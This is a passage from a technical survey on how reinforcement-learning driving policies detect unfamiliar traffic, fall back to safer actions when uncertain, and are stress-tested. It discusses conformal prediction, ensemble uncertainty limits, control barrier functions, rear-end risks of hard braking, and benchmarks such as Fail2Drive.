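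Some detectors come with a statistical guarantee from *conformal prediction*, which sets the alarm threshold by comparing new scores with scores from familiar data. Cai and Koutsoukos (2020), in *Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, calculate what share of $n$ such calibration scores $\alpha_i$ are at least as high as the new score $\alpha$:

$$p = \frac{\left|\{i : \alpha_i \ge \alpha\}\right|}{n}$$

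The observation counts as an anomaly if $p$ is below a chosen limit $\varepsilon$. With 1,000 calibration scores and a limit of 0.01, this happens when fewer than ten are at least as high as the new one. A familiar observation then has at most about a 1% chance of causing a false alarm. This guarantee assumes that the new and calibration observations are *exchangeable*, meaning that their order carries no information. Consecutive moments in traffic are not exchangeable, because each depends on the last. The guarantee also doesn't cover how many unfamiliar situations the detector catches.

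Prashant and colleagues claim to guarantee that detection rate. Their detector has five conditional variational autoencoders, networks that learn to reconstruct the next state given the current one. The procedure works as follows:

1. Record the reconstruction errors of all five networks in the training environment and sort them from smallest to largest.
2. Choose a number $\delta$ between 0 and 1, and set the threshold at the error a fraction $\delta$ of the way up the list.
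3. Raise an alarm if all five errors for a new transition are at or above the threshold.

According to Prashant and colleagues, this guarantees that the detector catches a share $1-\delta$ of out-of-distribution transitions, or 95% with $\delta = 0.05$. But at that setting the threshold is so low that about 95% of the errors in familiar driving also exceed it. If the five networks' errors were independent, all five would exceed it and cause a false alarm in 77% of familiar transitions. Prashant and colleagues acknowledge that a high guaranteed detection rate brings a high false-alarm rate, and they use several networks partly to reduce it.

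The calibration data contain only familiar transitions, so the guarantee applies to unfamiliar ones only if we also assume that their errors are at least as large. A stationary car could violate this assumption if its next position is easy to reconstruct. The guarantee is also weaker because the detector requires all five networks' errors to exceed the threshold before it flags a transition as unfamiliar. If each network's error falls below the threshold in 5% of unfamiliar transitions, and never for two networks at once, the detector misses 25% of them.

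The measured results don't depend on this guarantee. In four simulated control tasks, the detector scored between 0.76 and 0.88 overall and beat four earlier detectors in each task. Its advantage was smaller for rarely visited states, such as unusually high speeds, which are the closest match to a speeding vehicle. For such states on the lunar lander, it scored 0.852, compared with 0.850 for a detector based on the uncertainty of the policy's value estimates. On a swinging pendulum, the uncertainty detector did better, with 0.823 to 0.797.

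### Detection within five seconds

The truck in the highway scene has to brake within 4.9 seconds of first sensing the stationary car. A detection score doesn't measure whether an alarm would come in time. PEDM had the best average score in OOD-RL-Bench but was the slowest to raise an alarm, because its threshold was the highest error in a set of ordinary runs. Many anomalous steps scored higher than the matching clean steps but still fell below that threshold. A lower threshold would bring earlier alarms, but also more false ones.

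When the lander's movements became larger than normal, the time-series detector scored 0.899, slightly below PEDM's 0.927, but raised its alarm after an average of 27 steps instead of 297. The time-series detector would therefore be the better choice for a vehicle. However, its average delay over all nine anomalies was 49 steps, which at ten observations per second would use up the truck's entire 4.9 seconds.

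Gardille and Ahmad (2023), in *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning via OOD Dynamics Detection in Autonomous Driving System*, measured the detection delay in a driving task. They trained an emergency braking policy in CARLA, a driving simulator, and used a transition model to detect changed conditions. The detection score was 0.82 when the car's acceleration was increased by 10%, and 0.93 in heavy rain at sunset, which made the car overestimate its distance to the obstacle. Both are good scores, but the statistical test became significant only after more than 50 observations, which took over five seconds at 0.1 seconds each.

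The test checks whether the average prediction error $\bar D$ differs from zero:

$$\tau = \frac{\bar D}{\hat\sigma / \sqrt{T}}$$

Here $\hat\sigma$ is the usual spread of the errors and $T$ is the number of observations. Reaching $\tau = 2$, roughly the 5% significance level, takes about 44 observations if the average error is 0.3 standard deviations, but only four if it is one standard deviation. A violently swerving car might therefore trigger an alarm much sooner than a slightly stronger engine did.

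Cai and Koutsoukos report shorter delays in a similar task. A car travelling at 90 to 100 km/h had to stop behind a stationary car about 100 metres ahead. In 92 of 200 runs, the rain grew heavier than in training. Their detectors caught all 92 cases and raised at most two false alarms in the other 108 runs. The average delay was about 0.6 to 1 second, depending on the settings. But they had trained the braking policy to stop for a stationary car, so only the weather was unfamiliar.

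*Adaptive Multi-Modal Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles* (Guo and Su, 2025) detects unfamiliar movements of other vehicles by applying CUSUM to the errors of path-prediction models on real traffic recordings. The anomalies were recorded paths altered within physical limits. Detection took 8.2 steps on average when the detector had the exact error distribution after the change, and 12.4 when it had no information about that distribution. *Building Real-time Awareness of Out-of-distribution in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) found delays of 3 to 8 samples for earlier versions of the method, depending on how much information the detector had about the error distributions.

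A delay of 12.4 steps lasts 1.2 seconds at ten steps per second, but 6.2 seconds at two steps per second, which is too long for the truck. The error measure can add to the delay. Guo and Su's main measure averages the error over the whole predicted path, so the vehicle can't calculate it until the predicted period has passed.

Guo and Su also found that a single threshold works poorly in some traffic, because prediction errors alternate between low and high levels even in familiar driving. Their detector estimates the current level and adjusts its threshold to match. In simulations where the level persisted for a while before switching, this cut the detection delay from 18.7 to 11.2 steps and made false alarms rarer.

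### Unfamiliar but harmless

In one of Cai and Koutsoukos's ordinary runs, the anomaly score rose as the car passed a speed-limit sign, which the autoencoder reconstructed poorly. The sign posed no danger, and the score fell once the car had passed it. In another experiment, they painted misleading lines on the road to confuse a driving network trained on human driving. The detector raised an alarm in all 105 runs, but the car crashed in only 69. They left distinguishing harmful lines from harmless ones to future research.

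Lin, Dutta and colleagues (2025) show the same in *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios*, using a small DQN policy that balances a pole on a cart. They changed gravity and the pole's length and mass, then compared the resulting movements with those from training. Under many settings, the movements would have been very unlikely in training, yet the policy still kept the pole upright and the cart within bounds.

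Lin and colleagues propose predicting safety violations directly. For a truck, such a monitor could predict the gap to the nearest vehicle over the next few seconds and raise an alarm if the smallest predicted gap fell to zero. A stationary car two lanes away would cause no alarm, however unfamiliar it was. The monitor would also flag a familiar car that was dangerously close, which a novelty detector might miss. Lin and colleagues tested their monitor on a small race car among stationary obstacles and on another race car among moving ones. It predicted collisions early and missed few, even in unfamiliar conditions.

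The monitor assumes error-free information about the vehicle's state, the map and the obstacles. It also relies on predictions that may be wrong in unfamiliar traffic. To allow for these errors, Lin and colleagues use *adaptive conformal prediction*, which widens the predicted range after each miss and narrows it after each success. The method guarantees a chosen long-run error rate without assumptions about the traffic.

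One emergency is too short for that guarantee to help much. If the target error rate is 5% and the method adjusts in steps of 0.05, the guarantee keeps the actual error rate over $T$ predictions within $20/T$ of the target. At ten predictions per second, that margin takes 400 predictions, or 40 seconds, to shrink to five percentage points. Over the truck's five seconds the margin is 40 percentage points, so nearly half the predicted ranges could be wrong without violating the guarantee.

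## What the vehicle does after a warning

A warning helps only if the vehicle's response is safer than the action it replaces. In the highway study, the truck braked hard whenever the coefficient of variation ($c_v$) was too high for every action, and this prevented a crash in the one scene where hard braking was needed. Hoel and colleagues later counted collisions over many runs at an intersection. In a further study of a busier junction, they also measured how much time the caution added.

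### Giving way at an intersection

In the 2020 intersection study, the ego vehicle approached at 10 m/s while one to four other vehicles came along the crossing road. In training, those vehicles had desired speeds of 8 to 12 m/s. A quarter of them stopped at the intersection, and the rest drove through regardless of what the ego vehicle did. Four times a second, the policy chose between taking the way, giving way and following one of the other vehicles. A conventional speed controller carried out the choice, keeping acceleration within 5 m/s² and changing it only gradually. The policy gained 1 point for a successful crossing, lost 1 point for a collision and received a small penalty for jerky driving.

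The rule for refusing actions was the same as on the highway, but with a limit of 0.2. The fallback action was to give way, braking at up to 10 m/s², which is about as hard as tyres allow on a dry road. The braking could start abruptly.

In familiar traffic, the ensemble policy had fewer collisions than a standard DQN policy, but it still had some. In one, it braked too late to avoid the other vehicle. Its $c_v$ had risen sharply beforehand, while it was still choosing the wrong actions. With the rule switched on, the ego vehicle braked early enough. None of the 100 familiar test runs ended in a collision with the rule on, though few had without it.

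Hoel and colleagues think $c_v$ stays high in such states because they occur too rarely in training for the networks to fully cancel their random priors. The rule can therefore also catch rare dangers within the training distribution.

In the unfamiliar tests, all the crossing vehicles drove at the same speed, which was varied from 10 to 20 m/s. The rule prevented most of the collisions, and the ego vehicle used the fallback action in more runs as the speed rose. In one case, a vehicle approached at 20 m/s, and the Q-values of both the DQN policy and the ensemble favoured crossing ahead of it. Without the rule, this led to a crash. A vehicle 40 metres away takes at least 3.3 seconds to arrive when driving at training speeds, but only 2 seconds at 20 m/s. With the rule on, $c_v$ exceeded 0.2 for every action just as the ego vehicle neared the last point where it could still stop, and the fallback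 action prevented the crash.

Some of this improvement may come from the stronger brakes. From 10 m/s, the fallback action can stop the vehicle in 5 metres. The give-way action needs about 15 metres, because the controller takes a second to reach a deceleration of 5 m/s². The fallback action can therefore prevent collisions that the policy could not have avoided even with perfect Q-values. A fairer comparison would have let the DQN policy brake equally hard.

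### Faster cars at a busy junction

In the 2021 study, Hoel and colleagues trained a 12-metre truck to cross a road on which a new car appeared every two seconds on average. The cars had desired speeds of 10 to 15 m/s. The truck could stop, hold its speed or go, and its braking was limited to 3 m/s². To test the truck with unfamiliar speeds, they gradually raised the cars' maximum speed to 25 m/s. They started the truck close to the junction at 7 m/s, with a clear view, so that hidden cars would not affect the results.

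This time the rule used the variance of the ensemble's Q-values:

$$\pi(s) = \begin{cases} a^* & \text{if } \sqrt{\operatorname{Var}_k[Q_k(s,a^*)]} < \sigma_e \\[1ex] \pi_{\text{backup}}(s) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $a^*$ is the action with the highest mean Q-value, and $\sigma_e$ is the largest acceptable standard deviation, in reward points. The highway rule selected the best action among those below this limit. The junction rule, as written, checks only the action with the highest mean Q-value and switches to a backup policy if that action exceeds the limit.

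When a car approached at 23 m/s, faster than the training maximum of 15 m/s, the variance was 57.8. A limit of $\sigma_e = 4$ allows a variance of at most 16, so the truck stopped and let the car pass. Without the limit, the truck pulled out and collided with the car within three seconds.

Over many runs without a limit on uncertainty, collisions became much more common as the cars got faster. A strict limit kept collisions close to zero, but more runs timed out because the truck had not crossed within 100 seconds. When one speeding car follows another, the uncertainty stays high and the truck keeps waiting.

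Waiting works for a single speeding car because the car soon leaves. A truck that stops behind a broken-down car avoids the crash, but the car won't move, so the truck may stay there for as long as its estimates remain uncertain.

### Settings that matter only in unfamiliar traffic

The prior scale $\beta$ and the number of networks $K$ had modest effects on the collision rate in familiar traffic. With ten networks, the rate was 3.0% without priors, 1.5% at $\beta = 300$ and 1.8% at $\beta = 1000$. With $\beta = 300$, it was 3.0% for three networks, 1.5% for ten and 1.9% for thirty. The crossing time rose from 29.4 seconds without priors to 44.6 at $\beta = 1000$.

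With faster cars, the rule prevented fewer collisions if $\beta$ was too small or there were too few networks, because the variance stayed below the limit and the truck pulled out. A designer who tuned these settings only on familiar traffic could therefore end up with a policy that drives well in that traffic but gives no warning about faster cars.

*A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework* found no consistent benefit from using more than five networks in an ensemble, but it tested this only on success rates, violations and reward. It did not measure how reliably the ensemble recognised unfamiliar vehicles.

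### The cost of caution in familiar traffic

A limit also makes the truck hesitate in familiar traffic. Hoel and colleagues measured this for their Ensemble Quantile Networks policy. They tested each trained policy in 1,000 familiar runs with part of the view blocked, and averaged the results over five training seeds. The limits in the table are standard deviations, and the crossing time is the average length of a run.

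| Policy | Limit on aleatoric uncertainty | Limit on epistemic uncertainty | Collisions | Crossing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | – | – | 4.0% | 31.7 s |
| Ensemble Quantile Networks | None | None | 0.9% | 32.0 s |
| Ensemble Quantile Networks | 3.0 | None | 0.6% | 33.8 s |
| Ensemble Quantile Networks | 2.0 | None | 0.5% | 38.4 s |
| Ensemble Quantile Networks | 1.5 | None | 0.3% | 47.2 s |
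| Ensemble Quantile Networks | 1.0 | None | 0.0% | 71.1 s |
| Ensemble Quantile Networks | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.0% | 48.9 s |

Using both limits removed all the collisions but made the average run about 50% longer. Almost all of that delay came from the aleatoric limit. With that limit alone, set at 1.5, the policy still collided in 0.3% of runs. Tightening it to 1.0 removed those collisions but added 24 seconds to the average run. Adding the epistemic limit instead also removed them, and added less than 2 seconds.

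This makes sense if chance is always present in dense traffic, where any car might turn or drive on, while inexperience arises only in a few odd situations. But 0.3% is only three collisions per 1,000 runs, so the comparison is based on very few events. The drawback is also small only in familiar traffic. With faster cars, a strict epistemic limit caused the timeouts.

Designers can change such limits after training, which is a practical advantage. A policy that instead learns caution by maximising the average of its worst outcomes, as the truck at the blind junction did, needs a separate training run for each level of caution.

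### When braking causes the crash

The backup policy at the junction stopped the truck only when there was room to stop before the junction, and otherwise carried out the action that the learned policy had chosen. Hoel and colleagues designed it this way because a truck standing in the middle of the junction would cause more collisions. Braking at 3 m/s², the truck needs 8 metres to stop from 7 m/s and 37.5 metres from 15 m/s. If the warning comes when the truck is closer to the junction than that, the truck still carries out the action that the rule has just classified as unreliable.

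Neither study could test the risk of a rear-end collision, because all the other vehicles came from the crossing road and none followed the ego vehicle. Suppose a car were following 10 metres behind, with both vehicles travelling at 10 m/s, and its driver reacted after one second and then braked at 8 m/s². If the ego vehicle braked at 5 m/s², the car behind would stop with almost 4 metres to spare. If the ego vehicle braked at 10 m/s², as the fallback action in the 2020 study allowed, the car behind would hit it at about 16 km/h.

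Brettin, Braun and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Blind Spot in Remote Driving*, simulated this danger for remotely driven cars that brake to a standstill when they lose their connection. They took about 186,000 starting situations from recordings of real traffic on a straight urban road and modelled how a human driver following the car would react. Any substantial immediate braking to a standstill led to high collision rates. They intended the simulation to show that such crashes are plausible and caution that it does not estimate how often they would happen on real roads.

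A driver behind can usually see why the car in front might brake, such as a red light or a pedestrian, but can't see a lost connection or disagreement between ten neural networks. Braking more gently gives that driver more time, but Brettin and colleagues point out that it also raises the risk of hitting something ahead. A truck approaching a broken-down car at 25 m/s has to brake hard anyway. If the unfamiliar vehicle is two lanes away, braking hard only adds the risk of being hit from behind.

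The fallback action in the highway study was the same in both cases. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) argues that a manoeuvre which ignores the vehicle's surroundings should not be called a "minimal risk manoeuvre", the industry's term for bringing an automated vehicle to a safe state. Such a manoeuvre might end safely, but that does not distinguish it from any other manoeuvre.

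A vehicle that stops without a collision can still be in a dangerous place. According to *Automated vehicles* (2026), experts do not usually consider it safe to stop in a motorway lane, even if every other option is riskier. The vehicle should then try to rejoin the traffic or reach the hard shoulder. *Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) studies more aggressive evasive manoeuvres for emergencies in which the usual ones are not enough. Evading an unfamiliar vehicle would require a reliable prediction of where that vehicle will go, which a policy that has just issued a warning may not have.

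*When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026) collects public reports of driverless vehicles whose stops caused trouble. In 2023, about ten robotaxis stopped at once in San Francisco's North Beach district and blocked its narrow streets. In 2026, a driverless vehicle reportedly stopped near the scene of a fatal shooting in Austin, Texas, and obstructed an emergency medical vehicle until first responders steered the driverless vehicle out of the way. Other vehicles stopped in traffic because of bad weather or a power cut. These incidents are weak evidence about measures of uncertainty, since the stops had many different triggers. But they show that a stop can still do harm when a simulation would count it as a success.

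### Handing over to a conventional planner

False alarms do less harm when the fallback can drive normally. *Identify, Estimate and Bound the Uncertainty of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Zhou, Cao and colleagues, 2023) uses a rule-based planner as its fallback. The planner generates several paths, predicts how the other vehicles will move and discards every path that would lead to a collision. It then picks the best remaining path based on comfort, efficiency and how well the path follows the route. If no path remains, it brakes.

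The vehicle carries out the learned action $a_{\text{rl}}$ instead of the planner's action $a_{\text{rb}}$ only under these conditions:

1. The mean Q-value of the learned action is at least as high as that of the planner's action.
2. The share of networks that give the learned action the higher Q-value is above a set level.
3. Training has covered both actions often enough in similar states.

The share in the second condition is

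$$P_o(s) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathbb{1}\big[Q_k(s,a_{\text{rl}}) > Q_k(s,a_{\text{rb}})\big]$$

where each term is 1 if network $k$ favours the learned action and 0 otherwise. This differs from measuring how far apart the estimates are. Suppose three networks value the learned action at 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, and the planner's action at 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. The estimates for each action vary widely, but all three networks favour the learned one, so the share is 100%. A limit on the variance might have refused it.

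All the networks can also give the wrong action the highest Q-value, much as the ten highway networks did on average. The third condition protects against this because it does not depend on the Q-values. If training never included a stationary car, the count for that state is zero and the planner takes over, even if the networks agree.

However, this counting method is hard to extend to a busy highway. Zhou and colleagues divided the range of each input into ten intervals and counted the training updates in each combination of intervals. Even 20 inputs, about a fifth of the highway policy's total, would give $10^{20}$ combinations, so almost every situation would have a count of zero.

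The method was tested in the CARLA simulator on left turns at a T-junction without traffic lights. A collision or five seconds at a standstill counted as a failure. The success rate rose from 67.2% to 94.8% over about 300,000 frames of training data, and the combined system did better than the planner alone at every stage. The DQN policy by itself did worse than the planner for roughly the first 120,000 steps.

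In one run, the vehicle first took the learned action, whose Q-values had a variance of 0.007. At the next decision, 0.2 seconds later, the learned action was to accelerate across the junction, possibly into a car turning left. That action had a variance of 0.028 and a training count of zero, so the planner braked almost to a stop. From 0.6 seconds on, the vehicle used the learned policy again and completed the turn.

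The variance alone was a less clear signal in three example states. It was 0.005 in a state with 431 training updates, 0.013 in one with 38 and 0.017 in one with none. A limit based only on the variance would have to fall between 0.013 and 0.017 to distinguish a little experience from none.

Both settings also needed tuning. If the vehicle used the learned action only when all the networks favoured it, or only after more than about 80 training updates, it missed good actions and the success rate fell. Zhou and colleagues say the method guarantees that the vehicle outperforms the planner. It did in their tests, but the first two conditions rely on learned Q-values, which can all be wrong in the same direction. The test traffic also came from the same simulator settings as the training traffic, so the study does not show how the method handles a stopped or speeding car.

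### Learning a different way to drive

Lecerf, Yemdji Tchassi and colleagues (2022), in *Automatically Learning Fallback Strategies with Model-Free Reinforcement Learning in Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios*, trained the fallback itself by reinforcement learning. In their simulation, a car turned left across oncoming vehicles travelling at 20 m/s. The best policy sped up and turned ahead of the first vehicle. To obtain an alternative, they trained a second policy with the same reward plus a penalty for driving like the first:

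$$R_{\text{extra}} = -\frac{\alpha}{M + \delta}$$

Here $M$ measures how much the two policies differ in the speeds they drive at, $\alpha$ was 1 and $\delta$ was 0.1. The penalty for identical driving is 10 points, twice the penalty for a collision. It falls to 1.1 points at $M = 0.8$, which is roughly where the second policy switched to a clearly different manoeuvre. That policy learned to slow down and turn through a gap between the oncoming vehicles.

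When the collision radius of the first oncoming vehicle was increased by 50% to represent uncertainty about its position, the original policy now collided with it, while the second policy remained safe. A car that usually turns ahead of oncoming traffic would therefore have a tested alternative when the first vehicle's position is uncertain.

But the second policy, though different, is not always safer. If the second oncoming vehicle were speeding, the gap between the two oncoming vehicles would close sooner than in training, and turning ahead of both might be better. The automated vehicle would need a way to choose the policy that suits the unfamiliar situation. Lecerf and colleagues left switching between policies to future work.

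### Tightening a safety constraint as uncertainty grows

The methods described so far switch abruptly from one driver to another. *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework* criticises such switches because they depend on hand-picked thresholds that may not suit another scenario. It instead corrects the policy's action slightly when uncertainty is low and more strongly when it is high.

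The correction uses a *control barrier function*, a number $h$ that is positive while the vehicle is safe and zero at the edge of safety. In this framework,

$$h = r^2 - d^2$$

where $r$ is the distance between the ego vehicle and another vehicle, and $d$ is the smallest distance allowed, including a buffer. At every time step, the vehicle must satisfy

$$\Delta h + \lambda h \ge 0$$

where $\Delta h$ is the change in $h$ over the step and $\lambda$ is a number between 0 and 1. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the safety margin may shrink by at most a tenth per step, so it can approach zero but never fall below it. If the policy's action would break this rule, the computer finds the closest steering and acceleration that obey it.

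The barrier calculation uses measured positions and speeds, and it assumes that other vehicles keep their current velocity. A stationary car and a car driving at a steady 55 m/s both fit this assumption, even if neither appeared in training. A barrier can therefore protect against them without any measure of uncertainty.

It can do so only if the brakes are strong enough. As a simplified example, let $h$ be the gap in metres between a truck travelling at 25 m/s and a stationary car, with ten time steps per second. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the rule would require no braking until the gap fell to 25 metres, and would then require about 25 m/s², six times what the highway truck can do. To stay within 4 m/s², $\lambda$ has to be about 0.016, and braking then begins at 156 metres. The framework's own barrier is more elaborate because it accounts for braking affecting the distance only through the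 speed. But the paper describes the same limitation, that sometimes no action within the vehicle's physical limits satisfies the constraint.

The framework adds two terms to the condition:

$$\Delta h + \hat w + \delta(\sigma) + \lambda h \ge 0$$

The term $\hat w$ is a small network's estimate of the error in the predicted change. The term $\delta(\sigma)$ depends on the total uncertainty $\sigma$, which combines aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty about the worst quarter of outcomes:

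$$\delta(\sigma) = \begin{cases} \eta(\sigma_\ell - \sigma) & \text{if } \sigma < \sigma_h \\ \eta(\sigma_\ell - \sigma_h) - 2\eta(\sigma - \sigma_h) & \text{if } \sigma \ge \sigma_h \end{cases}$$

The uncertainty stays below $\sigma_\ell$ 95% of the time and below $\sigma_h$ 97.5% of the time, and $\eta$ sets the strength of the adjustment. With invented values of 10 for $\sigma_\ell$, 12 for $\sigma_h$ and 0.1 for $\eta$, an uncertainty of 5 loosens the condition by 0.5. An uncertainty of 12 tightens it by 0.2, and one of 15 by 0.8.

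Loosening the condition weakens the barrier's protection. At the edge of safety, where $h$ is zero, a $\delta$ of 0.5 allows the next $h$ to be −0.5 if $\hat w$ is zero. The buffer may absorb this, but the mathematical guarantee no longer holds. The condition is also loosest when the networks agree most, so a policy gets the least correction when it is wrong but the networks agree. The percentiles and $\eta$ are also hand-picked, although their exact values matter less than a single cut-off would, because the response is gradual.

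The paper tested the framework on left turns across traffic that was about 50% denser than normal. In the table, a violation is a collision or a breach of traffic rules, and a frozen run is one where the vehicle made too little progress.

| Method | Success | Violations | Frozen runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning (SAC) | 61.3% | 35.3% | 3.3% |
| Recovery policy above a fixed risk threshold | 36.9% | 15.8% | 47.3% |
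| Fixed barrier | 8.5% | 3.4% | 88.1% |
| Framework without a barrier | 83.3% | 15.5% | 1.2% |
| Framework with an uncertainty-dependent barrier | 86.3% | 7.9% | 5.8% |

The uncertainty-dependent barrier halved the violations compared with the same framework without a barrier. The success rate rose by only three percentage points because the vehicle also froze more often. The fixed barrier had the fewest violations, mainly because the vehicle hardly moved.

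The barrier was active throughout training, and according to the paper, a nearly stationary vehicle collects too little varied experience to improve. The results therefore don't show that a fixed barrier would immobilise a policy that already drives well. The table also doesn't settle the criticism of fixed thresholds. The recovery policy took over when a network predicted a high risk of a violation, and the comparison doesn't include a rule triggered by disagreement within an ensemble, like that of Hoel and colleagues.

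Denser traffic is also only mildly unfamiliar, as the individual cars behave normally. The test closest to a broken-down car has three crashed vehicles blocking a left turn. The uncertainty rose sharply as the ego vehicle approached them, just as an oncoming car turned into the remaining space. The barrier made the ego vehicle brake, creep around the obstruction and let the other car go first. Once it was past, the uncertainty fell and the ego vehicle sped up again. A third crashed vehicle and another turning car then narrowed the exit, and the uncertainty rose again. The ego vehicle steered left to keep its distance and reached its destination.

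A rule that stopped the vehicle whenever uncertainty was high might have left it stopped in the junction. But this was a single drive, and the paper does not show how the fixed barrier or the framework without a barrier would have handled it. The crashed vehicles were stationary, so the barrier's assumption of constant velocity held exactly, and the ordinary distance constraint may explain much of the result.

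## How failures are searched for and measured in tests

Ordinary test runs rarely include stopped or speeding vehicles, so a good score is weak evidence that a policy can handle them. Testers have to add such vehicles deliberately. They can move one parameter, such as another car's speed, beyond its training range, or compare a familiar scene with a copy that differs in one respect. They can also use a program to search for situations that end in a crash.

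### Why more ordinary test runs do not help

Hoel and colleagues tested each highway policy in 100 runs with the same simulator settings as in training. Those settings never produce a stationary car, so more runs would not have revealed that the DQN policy brakes too late for one.

Failures that are possible but very rare are almost as hard to catch. If a failure has probability $p$ in each run, the chance of seeing it at least once in $n$ independent runs is

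$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

If a failure has probability $p$ in each independent run, a tester needs about $n = 3/p$ runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. For a failure that occurs once in 100,000 runs, that means about 300,000 runs, or almost a year of simulated driving at 100 seconds per run. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koren, Alsaif and colleagues, 2019) gives this inefficiency as a reason to search for failures instead of waiting for them.

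Recordings of real traffic have the same problem. *Can Vehicle Motion Planning Generalize to Realistic Long-tail Scenarios?* (Hallgarten, Zapata and colleagues, 2024) looked for difficult scenes in a standard test set from nuPlan, a collection of recorded driving with its own simulator, by examining the 51 scenes in which a leading planner, PDM-Closed, scored below 60%. Twenty of the low scores came from simulator faults, such as a vehicle that began the scene off the road. In eight scenes, the simulated traffic behaved unrealistically, for instance by running a red light. In another 13, the planner failed at something basic, such as moving off from a stop line. That left only ten difficult scenes, six with pedestrians and four with merging traffic. None contained an accident site or a parked vehicle that the planner had to overtake.

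### Moving one parameter past its training range

In a *parameter sweep*, the tester changes one number in steps, keeps the rest of the scene the same and counts failures over many runs at each value. The counts at values inside the training range serve as the baseline. Hoel and colleagues varied the speed of crossing cars at intersections and found that collisions became more common as it rose past the training maximum.

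A sweep, unlike a single scene, can show the point at which failures begin. On the highway, for example, a tester could lower the speed of the car ahead from 15 m/s to zero to see whether the DQN policy crashes only when that car is stopped or also when it is moving slowly. Hoel and colleagues did not report such a sweep.

The results can be hard to interpret because changing a setting from its training value often makes the task harder as well as less familiar. *DriveVLM-RL* (Huang, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) varied the number of other vehicles for three policies trained by reinforcement learning in a simulated town with 20 vehicles. The table gives the share of drives that reached their destination.

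| Policy | No vehicles | 20 vehicles, as in training | 40 vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatScene-PPO | 90% | 40% | 20% |
| VLM-RL | 77% | 40% | 27% |
| DriveVLM-RL | 70% | 57% | 33% |

The empty town and the crowded one both differ from the training condition, but all three policies did better in the empty one. The empty town was probably not very unfamiliar, since a policy that trains among 20 vehicles must often drive with no other vehicle nearby. But the table can't show how much of the decline at 40 vehicles comes from unfamiliarity and how much from heavier traffic.

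Each percentage also comes from only 30 drives, ten routes for each of three training runs. If those drives were independent, a measured rate of 57% would be compatible with a true rate from about 40% to 75%.

A reference driver helps testers tell whether a policy crashed because the situation was too difficult or because it was unfamiliar. Suppose a tester gradually shortens the distance at which the highway truck first senses the stationary car. Below 78 metres, a truck at top speed with no free lane beside it will crash whatever its policy does, because its brakes are too weak to stop it in time. A reference policy trained with stationary cars would crash there too. If the reference policy stopped safely at 150 metres but the original policy crashed, the original's lack of such training would be a much better explanation than the difficulty of the situation.

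Sweeps also become expensive when several parameters matter at once. Five parameters with ten values each make 100,000 different scenes, before any repeats.

### Matched pairs of familiar and unfamiliar scenes

A matched pair is two routes with the same location and surrounding traffic, one of which adds an unfamiliar element. *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) provides 100 such pairs in the CARLA simulator, and the 200 routes average 219 metres in length. The unfamiliar routes cover 17 new classes of scenario, including cars parked at odd angles, a vehicle ahead that brakes hard without brake lights, animals crossing the road, and roads blocked from edge to edge. Developers may not train on any of these scenarios.

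The test reports a success rate and a driving score, which reduces the share of the route completed by a penalty for each collision or other infraction. The *harmonic mean* of the two, $\text{HM} = 2 \cdot \text{DS} \cdot \text{SR} / (\text{DS} + \text{SR})$, is low if either is low. The *generalization gap* is the relative change from the familiar score to the unfamiliar one:

$$\text{gap} = \frac{S_{\text{unfamiliar}} - S_{\text{familiar}}}{S_{\text{familiar}}}$$

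Gerstenecker and colleagues tested seven learned models, each with three random seeds, and one driver with hand-written rules.

| Model | Success on familiar routes | Success on unfamiliar routes | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | 39.1% | 31.4% | −19.7% |
| UniAD | 36.3% | 27.6% | −24.0% |
| Orion | 52.0% | 46.0% | −11.5% |
| HiP-AD | 70.7% | 56.7% | −19.8% |
| SimLingo | 79.3% | 55.0% | −30.6% |
| TransFuser++ | 78.5% | 61.1% | −22.2% |
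| PlanT 2.0 | 85.0% | 58.0% | −31.8% |
| PDMLite-F2D (rules) | 97.0% | 95.3% | −1.8% |

The seven learned models' average success rate was 15 percentage points lower on unfamiliar routes than on familiar ones, a relative drop of 22.8%. PlanT 2.0, the best learned model on familiar routes, had the largest drop and did worse than TransFuser++ on unfamiliar ones.

The rule-based driver, which reads exact positions from the simulator, performed almost as well on the unfamiliar routes as on the familiar ones. Nearly all the unfamiliar routes are therefore drivable, so impossible scenes can't explain the learned models' failures. But Gerstenecker and colleagues had extended this driver specifically to handle the new scenes, so its performance doesn't show that rules generalise better than learning.

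The four models that drove well on familiar routes were HiP-AD, SimLingo, TransFuser++ and PlanT 2.0. Their harmonic mean fell by 7.2% on average when they only had to respond to the unfamiliar element by slowing down or stopping in a way they had practised. It fell by 33.6% when they had to steer around an unfamiliar obstacle, and by 53.6% when the scene required behaviour that was rare or absent in training, such as waiting behind a complete blockage.

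### Blocked roads and walls

In the fully blocked scenes, trucks, vans or hay bales close the whole road. The vehicle has to stop and wait 60 seconds for the simulator to remove them. The models had trained only with obstacles they could drive around.

PlanT 2.0 lost 69.5% of its harmonic-mean score in these scenes, the largest loss of any model. It receives the exact position of every object, so poor perception can't be the reason. TransFuser++, which uses a camera and a laser scanner, lost 26.7%. In one run it correctly detected the vehicle across the road but still planned to continue at full speed.

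The highway truck failed in a similar way. Its DQN policy braked too late even though it received the exact position and speed of the stationary car, so better sensors would not have helped there either.

In the more extreme wall scenes, a large wall stands across the road, and four of the five walls show a life-size photograph of a road. All four of the stronger models fell from a harmonic mean of around 100 to zero. Some of them treated the photograph as more road, and SimLingo identified a vehicle in it. But a harmonic mean of zero means the models never succeeded, so they must have failed at the plain brick wall too. TransFuser++ failed even though its laser scanner measures distance directly.

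These pairs are imperfectly matched. A blocked road or a wall is paired with an ordinary stretch of empty road, so the gap includes both the difficulty of having to stop and the unfamiliarity of the obstacle.

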